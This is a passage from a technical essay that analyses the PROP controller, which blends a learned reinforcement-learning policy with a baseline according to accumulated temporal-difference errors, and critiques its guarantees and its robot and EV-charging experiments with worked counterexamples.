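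Reinforcement learning normally uses these errors to correct the estimate. Q-learning, a standard method, adds a small fraction of each error to the forecast that produced it. In the robot example with a forecast of 40, a cost of 2 and a new forecast of 45, the error is 7, so a fraction of 0.1 would raise the forecast from 40 to 40.7. The controller considered here only records the errors and leaves the estimate unchanged. This is less ambitious than learning the values during the run. Jia and Zhou consider it generally too ambitious to expect effective learning from a single finite run with no resets, because such a run provides too little data.

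"Temporal-difference error" has two meanings, which Rojas and Lee (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, trace to a 1988 paper by Richard Sutton. One is the difference between a target and a forecast, as in the formula for $\delta_t$. The other is the change between successive forecasts, which Rojas and Lee measure as the change a training update makes to a forecast, divided by the update's step size. The two are equal if the estimate is a table with a separate entry for each state and action, but they can differ for a neural network, where the same parameters produce all the forecasts. A frozen estimate receives no updates, so the second error would always be zero and only the first is useful for setting trust.

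### Forecast errors and luck

The estimated error depends on how wrong the forecasts are at both ends of the step. Let

$$\zeta^V_t(x)=\widetilde V_t(x)-V^*_t(x),\qquad \zeta^Q_t(x,u)=\widetilde Q_t(x,u)-Q^*_t(x,u)$$

be the value error at a state and the value error at a state and action. Both are positive when the forecast is too high. The Bellman equation gives the cost of the last step in terms of the true values:

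$$c_{t-1}(x_{t-1},u_{t-1})=Q^*_{t-1}(x_{t-1},u_{t-1})-\mathbb E_{x'}\big[V^*_t(x')\big],$$

where $x'$ again has the distribution $P_{t-1}(\cdot\mid x_{t-1},u_{t-1})$. Substituting this into the definition of $\delta_t$, then adding and subtracting $V^*_t(x_t)$, gives

$$\delta_t=\zeta^V_t(x_t)-\zeta^Q_{t-1}(x_{t-1},u_{t-1})+\xi_t,\qquad \xi_t=V^*_t(x_t)-\mathbb E_{x'}\big[V^*_t(x')\big].$$

The estimated error is therefore the value error at the new state, minus the value error at the previous state and action, plus a noise term $\xi_t$. The noise is the true value of the state the controller reached minus the average true value of the states it could have reached. Its mean is zero whatever happened earlier in the run.

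For action A with a forecast of 7, the value error at the previous state and action is $7-9=-2$, and the value error at either new state is 0. The noise is $-3$ or $+3$, so the estimated error is $0+2-3=-1$ or $0+2+3=5$. If the controller lands in the low-cost state, the estimated error is small and negative, even though the forecast was too low.

Equal errors in the values at the start and end of a step cancel in the temporal-difference error. For example, if every forecast is 3 too high, the excess has no effect until the last step. The value after the run is zero by definition, so the temporal-difference error on that step is 3 lower than it would be with correct forecasts.

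Li and colleagues' Lemma 4 is the average of this decomposition over all possible runs:

$$\mathbb E[\delta_t]=\mathbb E\big[\zeta^V_t(x_t)-\zeta^Q_{t-1}(x_{t-1},u_{t-1})\big].$$

The noise drops out because its mean is zero. The lemma implies that a perfect estimate has an expected error of zero at every step, but not that the error is zero in any particular run. The proof of Li and colleagues' main guarantee for grey-box advice nevertheless applies the lemma to individual runs, without the noise term. That step is correct if the transitions are deterministic, but not in general.

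A transition can be unpredictable to the controller without being random. In one of Li and colleagues' robot experiments, the path is fixed before the run but not available to the controller. Because the path is not random, the noise is zero, and a turn that the estimate did not include counts as a forecast error.

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, study a noise term of the same form and call it luck. They give the example of two people who each buy a lottery ticket. Only one of them wins, although both choices had the same expected reward. Pan and Schölkopf show that the total reward in any run is the expected reward from the starting state, plus the combined effect of the actions, plus the combined luck. For the costs and optimal values used here, the same argument gives

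$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}c_t(x_t,u_t)=J^*+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[Q^*_t(x_t,u_t)-V^*_t(x_t)\big]+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t.$$

The middle sum is the earlier breakdown of dynamic regret, before averaging. If the optimal expected cost is 100 and a run costs 110, the extra 10 may come from poor actions, bad luck or both, and the total cost alone is not enough to tell which.

In the one-state example, where the learned policy plays $u=1$ and the baseline plays $u=0$, there is no randomness and the errors are easy to compute. The lowest forecast at step $t$ is $T-t$, so

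$$\text{matching: }\;\delta_t=(3-2u)+(T-t)-\big[(T-t+1)+2(1-u)\big]=0,$$

$$\text{shifted: }\;\delta_t=(1+2u)+(T-t)-\big[(T-t+1)+2(1-u)\big]=4u-2,$$

where $u$ is the action taken at step $t-1$. In the matching environment the error is zero for every action, because the estimate is exact. In the shifted environment it is $+2$ for the learned action, which should have cost 1 according to the estimate and actually cost 3. For the baseline's action it is $-2$, because the estimate implied a cost of 3 and the actual cost was 1.

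An error of $-2$ is therefore not evidence that the learned policy is good. It arises because the estimate overstated the cost of the baseline's action, and that overstatement is also why the learned policy rejects the action. Each error tests only the forecast for the action that the controller took. At $u=1/2$ that forecast happens to be right, so the error is zero even though the estimate is wrong.

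### Adding up the errors

Let $D_t=\delta_1+\dots+\delta_t$ be the running total after $t$ steps. If the controller has followed the learned policy throughout, the forecast for each action taken is the lowest forecast in its state, so $\widetilde Q_{s-1}(x_{s-1},u_{s-1})=\widetilde V_{s-1}(x_{s-1})$. Each intermediate forecast then enters the sum twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. A sum that cancels in this way is a telescoping sum, and only its two ends remain:

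$$D_t=\sum_{s=0}^{t-1}c_s(x_s,u_s)+\widetilde V_t(x_t)-\widetilde V_0(x_0).$$

The running total of the temporal-difference errors is the cost so far, plus the current forecast of the remaining cost, minus the forecast made at the start. It measures how much the projected total cost of the run has risen since it began.

Suppose a run has three steps, the forecast at the start is 6, and the costs turn out to be 2, 5 and 2:

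| Step | Forecast before | Cost | Forecast after | Error | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The final running total is 3, the total cost of 9 minus the original forecast of 6. The intermediate forecasts affect when the error appears, but not this total. If the forecast had already risen to 7 after the first step, the first error would have been $2+7-6=3$ and the second $5+2-7=0$. The controller would have received the warning before incurring the cost of 5, while it could still change its action.

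If the controller departs from the learned policy, the forecast for its action is higher than the lowest forecast in that state, or at best equal to it. Let $g_s=\widetilde Q_s(x_s,u_s)-\widetilde V_s(x_s)$ be this predicted extra cost. The sum becomes

$$D_t=\sum_{s=0}^{t-1}c_s(x_s,u_s)+\widetilde V_t(x_t)-\widetilde V_0(x_0)-\sum_{s=0}^{t-1}g_s.$$

For example, suppose the controller takes the baseline's action at the middle step of the three-step run, and the forecast for that action is 7 instead of the learned action's 4. If the cost is again 5 and the forecast afterwards is again 2, the error at this step is $5+2-7=0$. The final running total is $9-6-3=0$. The run still costs 3 more than the original forecast, but the forecast for the baseline's action already included this extra cost. Without subtracting the 3, cautious steps would count against the learned policy even when the estimate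 was right about them.

The subtraction relies on the estimate, though, so it can also remove costs that never occurred. In the shifted environment, the estimate predicts an extra cost of 2 for every step on which the controller plays the baseline's action, even though that action is the best one. If the controller plays it on all 100 steps, the total cost is 100, as forecast at the start, and the running total ends at $100-100-200=-200$. With fixed trust of 0.75, the total cost is 250 and the predicted extra cost is 50, so the running total ends at $250-100-50=100$. The dynamic regret in that run is 150, and the running total is lower because it subtracts the predicted 50.

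The link to regret holds more generally. The projection lemma's term for forecast errors is, in the notation used here, $\mu_t=\zeta^V_t(x_t)-\zeta^Q_t(x_t,u_t)$. Adding up the decomposition of $\delta_t$ and regrouping the value errors by step gives

$$D_t=\sum_{s=0}^{t-1}\mu_s+\zeta^V_t(x_t)-\zeta^V_0(x_0)+\sum_{s=1}^{t}\xi_s.$$

The controller cannot observe $\mu_s$, because it depends on the true Q-values. It can observe the running total $D_t$, which differs from the sum of the $\mu_s$ only by the value errors at the two ends and the accumulated noise. If the value errors are bounded, so is the difference between the two end errors, however long the run is. In a deterministic environment, a large positive sum of the $\mu_s$ therefore makes $D_t$ large as well. This is the main reason $D_t$ is useful to PROP.

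With a perfect estimate, only the noise term remains, so the running total is entirely luck. If the controller also follows the learned policy, the cost so far plus the current forecast is a martingale, a process whose expected next value always equals its current value, like a gambler's wealth in a fair game. Jia and Zhou base their analysis on this property, which they prove in continuous time for the value function of any fixed policy. They note that the discrete-time version is equivalent to the Bellman equation.

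They also prove the converse, that a forecast is the true value function if it has the correct values at the end of the run and the cost so far plus the forecast is a martingale from every starting time and state. A controller with one run sees only one path from one starting state, so it cannot fully check the martingale condition. It can find evidence against the forecast but cannot confirm that the forecast is right everywhere.

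### Why the signs matter

It might seem safer to add up the squares or absolute values of the errors, so that a positive error could not cancel a negative one. With random transitions, however, both measures confuse luck with bad forecasts. Action A shows the difference, again with correct forecasts of 4 and 10 for the two possible next states:

| Forecast for A | Possible errors | Mean error | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
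|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (correct) | −3 or +3 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| 7 (too low by 2) | −1 or +5 | 2 | 3 | 13 |

The mean absolute error is the same for the correct forecast and the wrong one. The mean squared error is higher for the wrong forecast, but a controller that measures 13 cannot separate out the 9 that is noise. A deterministic step with an error of 3 every time would also give a mean squared error of 9. Only the mean of the signed errors equals the exact temporal-difference error in both rows.

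Over a longer run, the noise in the signed errors largely cancels. Each noise term has mean zero given everything before it, so the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add. If the noise is $+3$ or $-3$ at each of 100 steps, its sum has a standard deviation of $3\sqrt{100}=30$. An exact error of 2 at every step adds 200 to the running total, which is far larger than that. As the run gets longer, the noise in the average error per step shrinks towards zero, but the noise in the running total keeps growing. A rule based on the total can therefore still give false alarms.

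*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) derives the general formula for the squared error. Without discounting, it is

$$\mathbb E\big[\delta_t^2\mid x_{t-1},u_{t-1}\big]=\mathrm{TD}_t^2+\operatorname{Var}\big(\widetilde V_t(x_t)\mid x_{t-1},u_{t-1}\big).$$

The second term is the variance of the forecast from the next state. For the wrong forecast in the table, the formula gives $4+9=13$. According to *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the variance remains non-negligible even when the estimate is close to the optimal values. Subtracting it would require the transition probabilities, which the controller lacks.

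A second, independent draw of the next state from the same state and action would solve the problem. The controller could compute one error from each draw and multiply them. Because the draws are independent, the average product is the square of the exact error. With the forecast of 7, the four equally likely products are $1$, $-5$, $-5$ and $25$, and their average is 4. Needing two draws when only one is available is called the double-sampling problem.

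*Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning* credits this remedy to Baird's *Residual Algorithms* (1995). Harmon, Baird and Klopf had already described the idea in a 1994 paper on a differential game, where they explain that training on squared errors in a random system requires two independently generated next states. Their own game was deterministic, so they needed only one.

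A simulator can easily supply a second draw, but a controller with only one run cannot get one. *Borrowing From the Future* (Zhu and Ying, 2019) instead takes the extra randomness from later steps of the same run. This works well when the transition probabilities change slowly from one state to the next, which is a substantial assumption for a controller that knows nothing about them. In a time-varying process, they would also have to change slowly over time.

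*Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* (2022) finds the same difficulty with absolute errors and with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. The problem disappears in deterministic systems. *Full Gradient DQN Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the Bellman equation then contains no average, so a second draw would be redundant. A controller that knew its environment was deterministic could therefore use squared or absolute errors, and so also detect forecast errors that cancel in a signed sum.

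In a random environment, squared errors can even favour a wrong forecast over a correct one. Jia and Zhou show this with a particle that starts at position 0 and moves randomly until time 1, with no tendency in either direction. The task is to forecast its final position from its position $x$ at time $t$. The correct forecast is simply $x$. They consider forecasts of the form $[1+\theta(1-t)]\,x$, which are correct when $\theta=0$. With very short time steps, the expected sum of squared errors is

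$$\int_0^1\big[1+\theta(1-t)\big]^2dt=1+\theta+\tfrac13\theta^2.$$

This is 1 for the correct forecast but falls to 0.25 at $\theta=-3/2$. In a simulation, training on squared errors converged to $-3/2$. At time 0.1 this gives a forecast of $-0.35x$, which has the wrong sign. Its squared errors are smaller because it changes less when the particle moves randomly. The signed errors add up to the particle's final position for every $\theta$, because the forecast is 0 at the start and correct at the end, so their sum is the same for both forecasts.

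## Setting trust from the running total of errors, and how the rule performed in tests

With grey-box advice, PROP sets its trust budget from the running total $D_t$ of the estimated temporal-difference errors. The more costs exceed the forecasts, the closer PROP stays to the baseline. It then chooses its action by the same projection as with fixed trust.

### The rule, step by step

Before the run, the controller needs the two policies, the value estimate and two constants, $L_Q$ and $\beta$. The constant $L_Q$ is an upper limit on how steeply the value estimate changes with the action, and $\beta$ sets how strongly trust reacts to errors. The running total starts at $D_0=0$. At each step $t$, the controller does the following:

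1. It observes the state $x_t$.
2. If $t\ge 1$, it computes the latest error $\delta_t$ and adds it to the running total.
3. It queries both policies, which gives the learned action $\widetilde u_t$ and the baseline's action $\bar u_t$.
4. It computes the action gap $\eta_t$ between them.
5. It subtracts $\beta/L_Q$ times the running total from the gap, and uses zero if the result is negative.
6. It starts from the baseline's action and moves towards the learned one as far as the budget allows.
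7. It takes the resulting action $u_t$, pays the cost and stores the forecast $\widetilde Q_t(x_t,u_t)$ for the next step.

Steps 4 and 5 give Li and colleagues' formula for the budget:

$$R_t=\Big[\eta_t-\frac{\beta}{L_Q}D_t\Big]^+.$$

The procedure needs very little memory, but it must have a forecast for the action it took, which is often a mixture that neither policy suggested. The value estimate therefore has to cover the whole action set, not just the two suggested actions.

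If the gap is not zero, the trust coefficient is

$$\lambda_t=\min\Big\{1,\;\Big[1-\frac{\beta D_t}{L_Q\,\eta_t}\Big]^+\Big\}.$$

Trust is full when the running total is zero or negative. It falls linearly as the total rises and reaches zero when the total is $L_Q\eta_t/\beta$.

In the shifted environment of the one-state example, suppose the run has 100 steps, $\beta=0.5$ and $L_Q=2$. The baseline plays 0 and the learned policy plays 1, so the gap is always 1. At step 0 there are no errors yet, so the budget is 1 and the controller plays $u=1$. The forecast for this action was 100, but the action costs 3 and the forecast for the remaining steps is 99. The error is $3+99-100=2$, which makes the running total 2. At step 1 the budget is

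$$R_1=1-\frac{0.5}{2}\times 2=0.5,$$

and the controller plays $u=0.5$. A single bad surprise has halved its trust. With $\beta=0.25$ it would have played 0.75 at this step, and with $\beta=1$ it would have gone straight to the baseline's action. In the matching environment all errors are zero, so for any $\beta$ the controller plays $u=1$ throughout.

### What the two constants do

Dividing the running total by $L_Q$ converts it from a cost into a distance between actions, because $L_Q$ has units of cost per unit of distance. The budget is also a distance between actions. In the one-state example, $L_Q=2$ because the forecast falls by 2 as the action goes from 0 to 1.

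$\beta$ limits the forecast loss PROP can accept in one step, relative to the running total $D_t$. When $D_t$ is positive and the budget has not reached zero, PROP stops at a distance of $\beta D_t/L_Q$ from the learned action. As in the projection lemma, the forecast for PROP's action is then at most $\beta D_t$ above the lowest available. In the worked example the limit is $0.5\times2=1$, and the forecast for $u=0.5$ is exactly 1 above the minimum. With $\beta=1$, the forecast loss in one step is at most the whole running total, but the controller may incur the same loss again at every later step while the total stays unchanged.

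Only the ratio $\beta/L_Q$ affects the controller's behaviour, so in practice there is one constant to choose. This helps because $L_Q$ is hard to know for a neural network. $L_Q$ must also be at least as large as the estimate's steepest slope, which can depend on the range of actions. If the estimate contained a term $u^2$, for example, that term's slope would be at most 10 for actions between $-5$ and 5 but up to 200 for actions between $-100$ and 100. The same $\beta$ would then give a ratio 20 times smaller for the wider range. Readers can therefore tell little about how cautious a controller is from $\beta$ unless they also know $L_Q$.

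At $\beta=0$ the controller always follows the learned policy. At a very large $\beta$, it follows the learned policy completely while the running total is zero or negative, and switches to the baseline as soon as the total is slightly positive. The first action always comes from the learned policy. In their tests, Li and colleagues use $\beta=\infty$ to mean the baseline on its own, not the limit of the formula.

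For the same running total of errors, the trust coefficient is higher when the two policies' actions are further apart. Suppose $\beta/L_Q=0.1$ and the running total is 20, so the controller stops 2 units short of the learned action. If the two policies suggest accelerations that are 2 apart, the controller takes the baseline's, and the trust coefficient is 0. If they are 10 apart, the coefficient is 0.8, and if they are 100 apart, it is 0.98.

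This seems to be the opposite of what safety requires. If a learned policy suddenly suggests an extreme acceleration, the gap widens and the budget grows. The controller holds back only after the costs of following that suggestion have entered the running total. With fixed trust, by contrast, the controller moves the same fraction of the way to the suggestion whatever the gap. PROP is designed around the forecast cost, since the forecast loss is at most $\beta D_t$ whether the gap is small or large. However, that limit is only as reliable as the forecasts, and a running total of 20 is already some reason to doubt them.

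### What the running total remembers

Every run starts with full trust because there are no errors to add up at step 0. Setting $D_0$ to a positive number would make the start more cautious. But if the estimate were exact and the environment deterministic, every later error would be zero and the total would stay at $D_0$. Trust would then stay at the same reduced level until the last step, as it does in a controller with fixed trust.

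After that, PROP weights all errors equally, so the first error of the run counts as much at step 99 as the latest one. Li and colleagues motivate the formula by saying that a non-zero error calls for a smaller budget, but the formula depends on the error's sign, so a negative error raises the budget again.

For example, let the gap be 1, with $\beta=0.5$ and $L_Q=2$ as before, and suppose the same four errors occur in two different orders:

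| After step | Error (good news first) | Running total | Trust | Error (bad news first) | Running total | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | −4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |

The final trust is the same in both orders because it depends only on the sum, but the controller behaves very differently along the way. When the favorable error comes first, the initial $-4$ fully offsets the next error, and trust stays at 1. When unfavorable error comes first, the controller has completely dropped the learned policy after two steps.

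The trust coefficient cannot exceed 1, but the running total can fall without limit, so good surprises still offset later bad ones even when they can't raise trust any further. After 50 errors of $-1$, the total is $-50$. If the environment then changes and each error becomes $+2$, the controller follows the learned policy without restriction for another 25 steps. The total can also rise far above the level at which trust reaches zero, and the higher it rises, the more good surprises it takes to restore trust.

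Trust does not recover when the errors stop, because an error of zero leaves the total unchanged. In the table, trust stays at 0.5 for as long as the forecasts are exactly right. Staying cautious is sensible if a permanent fault in the value estimate caused the earlier errors, but not if the cause was a brief gust of wind.

### Tests on a simulated robot

Li and colleagues tested the rule in two experiments with the path-following robot, each over 1,000 training episodes and five random runs. The learner was deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic method in which one network, the critic, learns the value estimate and another, the actor, learns to choose the action with the lowest estimate. The theory assumes that the learned action exactly minimizes the estimate, but an actor network only approximates that action.

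The predictive baseline reduces to a linear quadratic regulator when future disturbances are assumed to be zero. This regulator is a feedback rule, $\bar u_t=-Kx_t$, with a fixed matrix $K$ that follows from the laws of motion and the cost weights.

DDPG was still training during the tests, so the learned policy was almost untrained at first and changed from one episode to the next. The formula adds up errors from the start of a run, so each episode began with full trust, however badly the previous one had gone. The theory, by contrast, considers a single run.

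The first experiment used a rose-shaped path with several petals. The target's movement along the path acts as a disturbance on the tracking error, and the baseline does not anticipate turns. A learner trained on the same path in every episode could do better, but DDPG on its own did not converge. Values of $\beta$ from 5 to 25 gave the best results.

This result is encouraging for the rule, since a learner that fails on its own is a realistic problem. But the theory addresses a different problem, which is whether a policy suits the environment once training is over. The test also provides little evidence about random transitions, because the path was fixed in advance.

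The second experiment tested a sudden change in the disturbance, which was random with a standard deviation of 0.05. Its mean was 0.5 for the first 700 episodes and $-0.5$ for the remaining 300. If the disturbance acts on the robot's position relative to the target, the change amounts to a steadily moving target reversing direction.

A one-dimensional version shows why such a reversal worsens a learned policy's performance. Let the tracking error follow $x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t+w$, with a constant disturbance $w=0.5$. A baseline that uses $u=-0.5x$ settles at $x=1$. A policy that has learned to cancel the disturbance uses $u=-0.5x-0.5$ and settles at $x=0$, tracking perfectly. After the reversal, with $w=-0.5$, the baseline settles at $-1$, but the learned policy's correction now adds to the disturbance, so it settles at $-2$. If the cost is $x^2$, the baseline's cost stays at 1 per step, while the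 learned policy's rises from 0 to 4.

The baseline's cost stays constant in any linear system with a quadratic cost, as it does in this small version. Reversing the disturbances reverses every state and action under $u=-Kx$, and a quadratic cost does not change when all of them change sign. Apart from the noise and the effect of the starting state, the robot's baseline therefore had the same cost before and after the shift. This makes it useful for comparison, since any drop in PROP's reward must come from the learned policy.

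Li and colleagues ran this test with two action ranges. They judge the combination of consistency and robustness to be nearly optimal at $\beta=10$ when each component of the acceleration could range from $-100$ to 100, and at $\beta=1$ when the range was $-5$ to 5. At these values, rewards were high before the shift and recovered quickly afterwards. Most of the results appear only in charts of the average reward, trust coefficient and temporal-difference error for each $\beta$, so it is hard to tell how large the gains were.

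The recovery may have happened because PROP moved towards the baseline within each episode, as intended, or because DDPG learned the new disturbance from the episodes after the shift. Probably both happened. A controller with a single run can rely only on the move towards the baseline, so a better test would freeze the learned policy at episode 700 and measure how the cost changes within the first episode after the shift.

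Both experiments compare different values of $\beta$, including the learned policy alone and the baseline alone. A comparison with a fixed trust coefficient would have been more informative, because PROP's advantage over fixed trust is the paper's main theoretical claim. The charts give PROP's average coefficient, so if it was, say, 0.6 at some $\beta$, one could run the same robot with $\lambda=0.6$ throughout. PROP would have to do better than this fixed coefficient to provide evidence that the running total lowers trust at the right moments, and not just by a useful amount on average.

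The tests also used conditions that made the running total unusually easy to interpret. The system was linear, and the mean disturbance shifted by 1, which was 20 times the standard deviation of the noise. A single step after the shift was therefore enough to distinguish the new disturbance from noise.

The paper is also inconsistent about $\beta$. Its procedure specifies a value between 0 and 1, but the best results on the rose-shaped path came at 5 to 25, and the value for the wider action range was 10. These values do not contradict the theorem, which requires only that $\beta$ be positive, but someone who followed the stated procedure would have missed the settings that worked best. Li and colleagues say they did not fine-tune $\beta$, but they could compare the results of several values over hundreds of episodes, which a user with one run cannot do.

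### A test with charging data

Li and Sun (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution-Aware Electric Vehicle Charging*, applied an adapted version of PROP to electric car charging. Tongxin Li is the first author of both papers, so this is not an independent replication. The test is more realistic than the robot experiments, and the paper reports its main results as numbers.

The simulated station has two chargers and solar panels, and each episode is a day of 144 ten-minute steps in which the controller adjusts the charging rates. The baseline is the kind of predictive scheduling that Caltech's real charging station uses. It relies on drivers to enter their departure time and how much energy they need. These entries are often very inaccurate, so the controller has to work with an estimate of the state. The learned policy again comes from DDPG.

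The first 800 episodes use the real charging sessions of 1 May 2019, together with sunny weather. The last 400 use those of 1 July 2021, after the COVID-19 pandemic had changed drivers' habits, together with rain. Li and Sun ran the experiment ten times for each $\beta$ and averaged the rewards over episodes 600 to 800 and episodes 1,000 to 1,200. The rewards are negative because they represent costs, so a number closer to zero is better:

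| $\beta$ | Average reward before the shift | Average reward after | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (learned policy alone) | −2,380 | −3,780 | 907 | 1,771 |
| 0.1 | −1,813 | −2,386 | 447 | 878 |
| 1 | −1,827 | −2,320 | 295 | 419 |
| 10 | −2,155 | −2,192 | 42 | 70 |
| ∞ (baseline alone) | −2,153 | −2,153 | – | – |

Before the shift, PROP's cost was about 16% lower than the baseline's at $\beta=0.1$ and 15% lower at $\beta=1$. After the shift, PROP did not beat the baseline at any finite value of $\beta$. Its cost was 11% higher at $\beta=0.1$, 8% higher at $\beta=1$ and 2% higher at $\beta=10$. The learned policy alone had a cost 76% higher than the baseline's, so PROP avoided most of that increase. The baseline's cost is the same in both periods partly because Li and Sun normalised the rewards to keep it stable.

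With ten runs, the standard error of each average is at most the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{10}$. For $\beta=1$ this gives 93 before the shift and 132 after it. The gain of 326 before the shift is unlikely to be chance, but the loss of 167 afterwards could be. If both figures are accurate, $\beta=1$ gives a net gain as long as fewer than about two thirds of the episodes come after the shift.

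That calculation is too favourable because the averages leave out the first 200 episodes after the shift, when the learned policy is most out of date and protection matters most. By episode 1,000, DDPG had already trained on the new conditions for 200 episodes. The charts include those first 200 episodes, but the table would be a better guide to PROP's robustness if it did too.

The standard deviations matter to a user who has only one run. Before the shift, $\beta=0.1$ and $\beta=1$ gave almost the same average, but the standard deviation was about a third lower at $\beta=1$. After the shift, the standard deviation at $\beta=1$ was about half that at $\beta=0.1$. On these figures, $\beta=1$ is clearly the better choice of the two.

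Before the shift, PROP did better than both of the policies it combines. The learned policy alone was about 11% worse than the baseline, so picking the better of the two would be expected to give at best $-2{,}153$. PROP's guarantees do not predict this improvement. One possible explanation is that a mixture of two imperfect schedules can be better than either. Another is that the learned policy differs between rows. DDPG trains on the actions PROP takes, so at $\beta=0.1$ it learns from days on which the baseline partly guided the charging. If so, some of the benefit comes from better training data and would disappear if the learned policy were frozen.

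The table also shows that the choice of $\beta$ still matters. Values of 0.1 and 1 were best before the shift and 10 was the best finite value after it, but at 10 PROP performed almost the same as the baseline in both periods. An operator still has to choose between gains in normal conditions and protection after a change, much as with a fixed $\lambda$. The trade-off looks milder here, since at $\beta=1$ a 15% gain before the shift was followed by a loss of only 8%. But Li and Sun, like the earlier paper, did not test fixed trust, so it is unclear whether the running total is what makes the trade-off milder.

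The values of $\beta$ are not comparable with those in the robot tests, because Li and Sun leave $L_Q$ out of the formula, so their $\beta=1$ corresponds to $\beta=L_Q$ in the original version. Their formula for the temporal-difference error also differs from the original, apparently because of a misprint. It adds the highest forecast from the new state to the cost just incurred, whereas the learned policy picks the action with the lowest forecast. In the matching environment of the one-state example, this formula would give an error of 2 at every step even though the estimate is exact, and PROP would soon abandon a perfect policy.

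The mix-up probably arose because reinforcement-learning software usually works with rewards, for which the highest forecast is the right one. When PROP is implemented with rewards, a positive error means that things went better than forecast, so the controller must also add $\beta/L_Q$ times the running total to the gap instead of subtracting it.

The charging sessions come from real data, but each half of the experiment repeats a single day, and the simulated sunlight barely varies within either half (its mean is 10 in the first and 0 in the second, with a standard deviation of 0.05). This is therefore another test with a large shift and little randomness. Drivers' behaviour and the weather also change at the same moment, so the results don't show which change PROP handled better. Li and Sun list tests at real charging sites as future work.

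No independent replication of either set of tests appears to have been published. Some later work on adaptive trust takes other approaches. *Learning-Augmented Control* (2025), for example, adjusts trust during the run based on predictions of the system's parameters, whose true values the controller learns after a delay. It leaves advice in the form of actions to future work.

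## When the learned policy is good: false alarms from random noise

Theorem 5.4 is Li and colleagues' main guarantee for PROP with grey-box advice. In its consistency half, they claim that with a perfect value estimate, PROP's expected cost equals the lowest achievable one, for some $\beta>0$. This is true if transitions are deterministic, but it can fail if they are random, because unlucky transitions raise the running total just as bad forecasts do. PROP then moves towards the baseline even though the learned policy is optimal.

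### The guarantee without randomness

A perfect estimate has no forecast errors and deterministic transitions add no noise, so every temporal-difference error is zero. The running total stays at zero, so the budget always equals the action gap and PROP takes the learned action at every step. That action is optimal, so the regret is zero for any $\beta$.

The proof requires slightly less than a perfect estimate, because only forecast errors at the states and actions that PROP visits matter. A wrong forecast for an action that PROP never takes is harmless, as long as the learned action is still the best one.

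In the cases PROP covers, the guarantee applies only when the error is exactly zero, and a small error can cause a large loss. Consider the matching environment of the one-state example, with $\beta=0.5$ and $L_Q=2$, and suppose every forecast is exact except those at step 0, which are all too low by 1. The learned action is still the best one at every step, so a controller with full trust would lose nothing. But the first temporal-difference error is $+1$ and all later ones are zero, so the running total stays at 1. Trust drops to 0.75 and stays there, and the controller loses 0.5 per step for the rest of the run. The total error $\varepsilon$ is 2 however long the run is, yet the ratio of expectations tends to 1.5.

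### A perfect estimate that loses trust

Now add a harmless random cost to the matching environment. At each step there is a surcharge $x_t$ of either 0 or 2, with equal probability, whatever the controller does. The surcharge is the state, so the controller sees it before acting. It starts at $x_0=0$, and the cost is

$$c_t(x,u)=x+3-2u.$$

The best action is still $u=1$. The surcharge averages 1, so the lowest achievable expected cost is 2 per step, except at step 0, where it is 1. Over the whole run this gives $J^*=2T-1$. The perfect value estimate is

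$$\widetilde Q_t(x,u)=x+2(T-t)-1+2(1-u),$$

and its minimum, at $u=1$, is $x+2(T-t)-1$. Substituting these into the definition of the temporal-difference error gives

$$\delta_t=x_t-1\qquad(1\le t<T).$$

Every error is therefore $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, whichever action the controller takes. The running total is a random walk, like the winnings of someone who bets 1 on each toss of a fair coin.

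With $\beta=0.5$ and $L_Q=2$, the budget formula subtracts a quarter of the running total from the gap of 1. Trust is 0.75 when the total is 1 and zero when the total is 4 or more. At step 100 of a longer run, the total is at least 4 if at least 52 of the 100 surcharges were 2. The probability of this is about 0.38, and PROP then ignores the learned policy completely, even though the policy is perfect.

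The loss is $2(1-\lambda_t)$ at each step, where $\lambda_t$ is the trust coefficient. Adding up its expected value gives the following results:

| Steps in the run | Expected regret | Ratio of expectations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 73 | 1.37 |
| 1,000 | 904 | 1.45 |
| 10,000 | 9,686 | 1.48 |

The ratio tends to 1.5. A random walk spends less and less of its time near zero, so late in a long run the total is almost always either far above 4 or far below zero, with equal probability. The expected loss per step therefore approaches 1, compared with an optimal cost of 2. The limit is the same for any fixed positive $\beta$, which affects only the speed of convergence.

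In this environment, the baseline alone has a ratio of about 2. A fixed trust of 0.5 has a ratio of about 1.5, the same as PROP's limit, and a fixed trust of 0.75 does better, at about 1.25. Adapting to the forecasts therefore gives PROP no advantage here over a moderate fixed $\lambda$.

Runs with the same perfect policy can also differ greatly from the average, because a random walk tends to stay on one side of zero for very long periods. By the arcsine law, a standard result on random walks, the walk spends more than 90% of its time above zero in about one long run out of five. In those runs PROP plays the baseline's action nearly all the time. In another fifth of runs, PROP plays it less than 10% of the time and loses very little.

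How soon this matters depends on the size of the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ per step, its sum has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt t$ after $t$ steps. Trust reaches zero at a total of $L_Q\eta/\beta$, where $\eta$ is the action gap, and noise typically takes about $(L_Q\eta/(\beta\sigma))^2$ steps to get there. This is 16 steps in the example, and would be 1,600 if the surcharge varied by a tenth as much. The tests by Li and colleagues involved very little randomness, which may be why they show no obvious sign of the problem.

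Their charts would also make it hard to spot, because they show the temporal-difference error averaged over all steps and tests. For the rose-shaped path, that average clearly converges at $\beta=10$, but trust can be lost completely even when the average is close to zero. In the example, a total error of 4 is enough to bring trust to zero, and a total of 10 after 100 steps is an average of only 0.1.

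### Where the proof goes wrong

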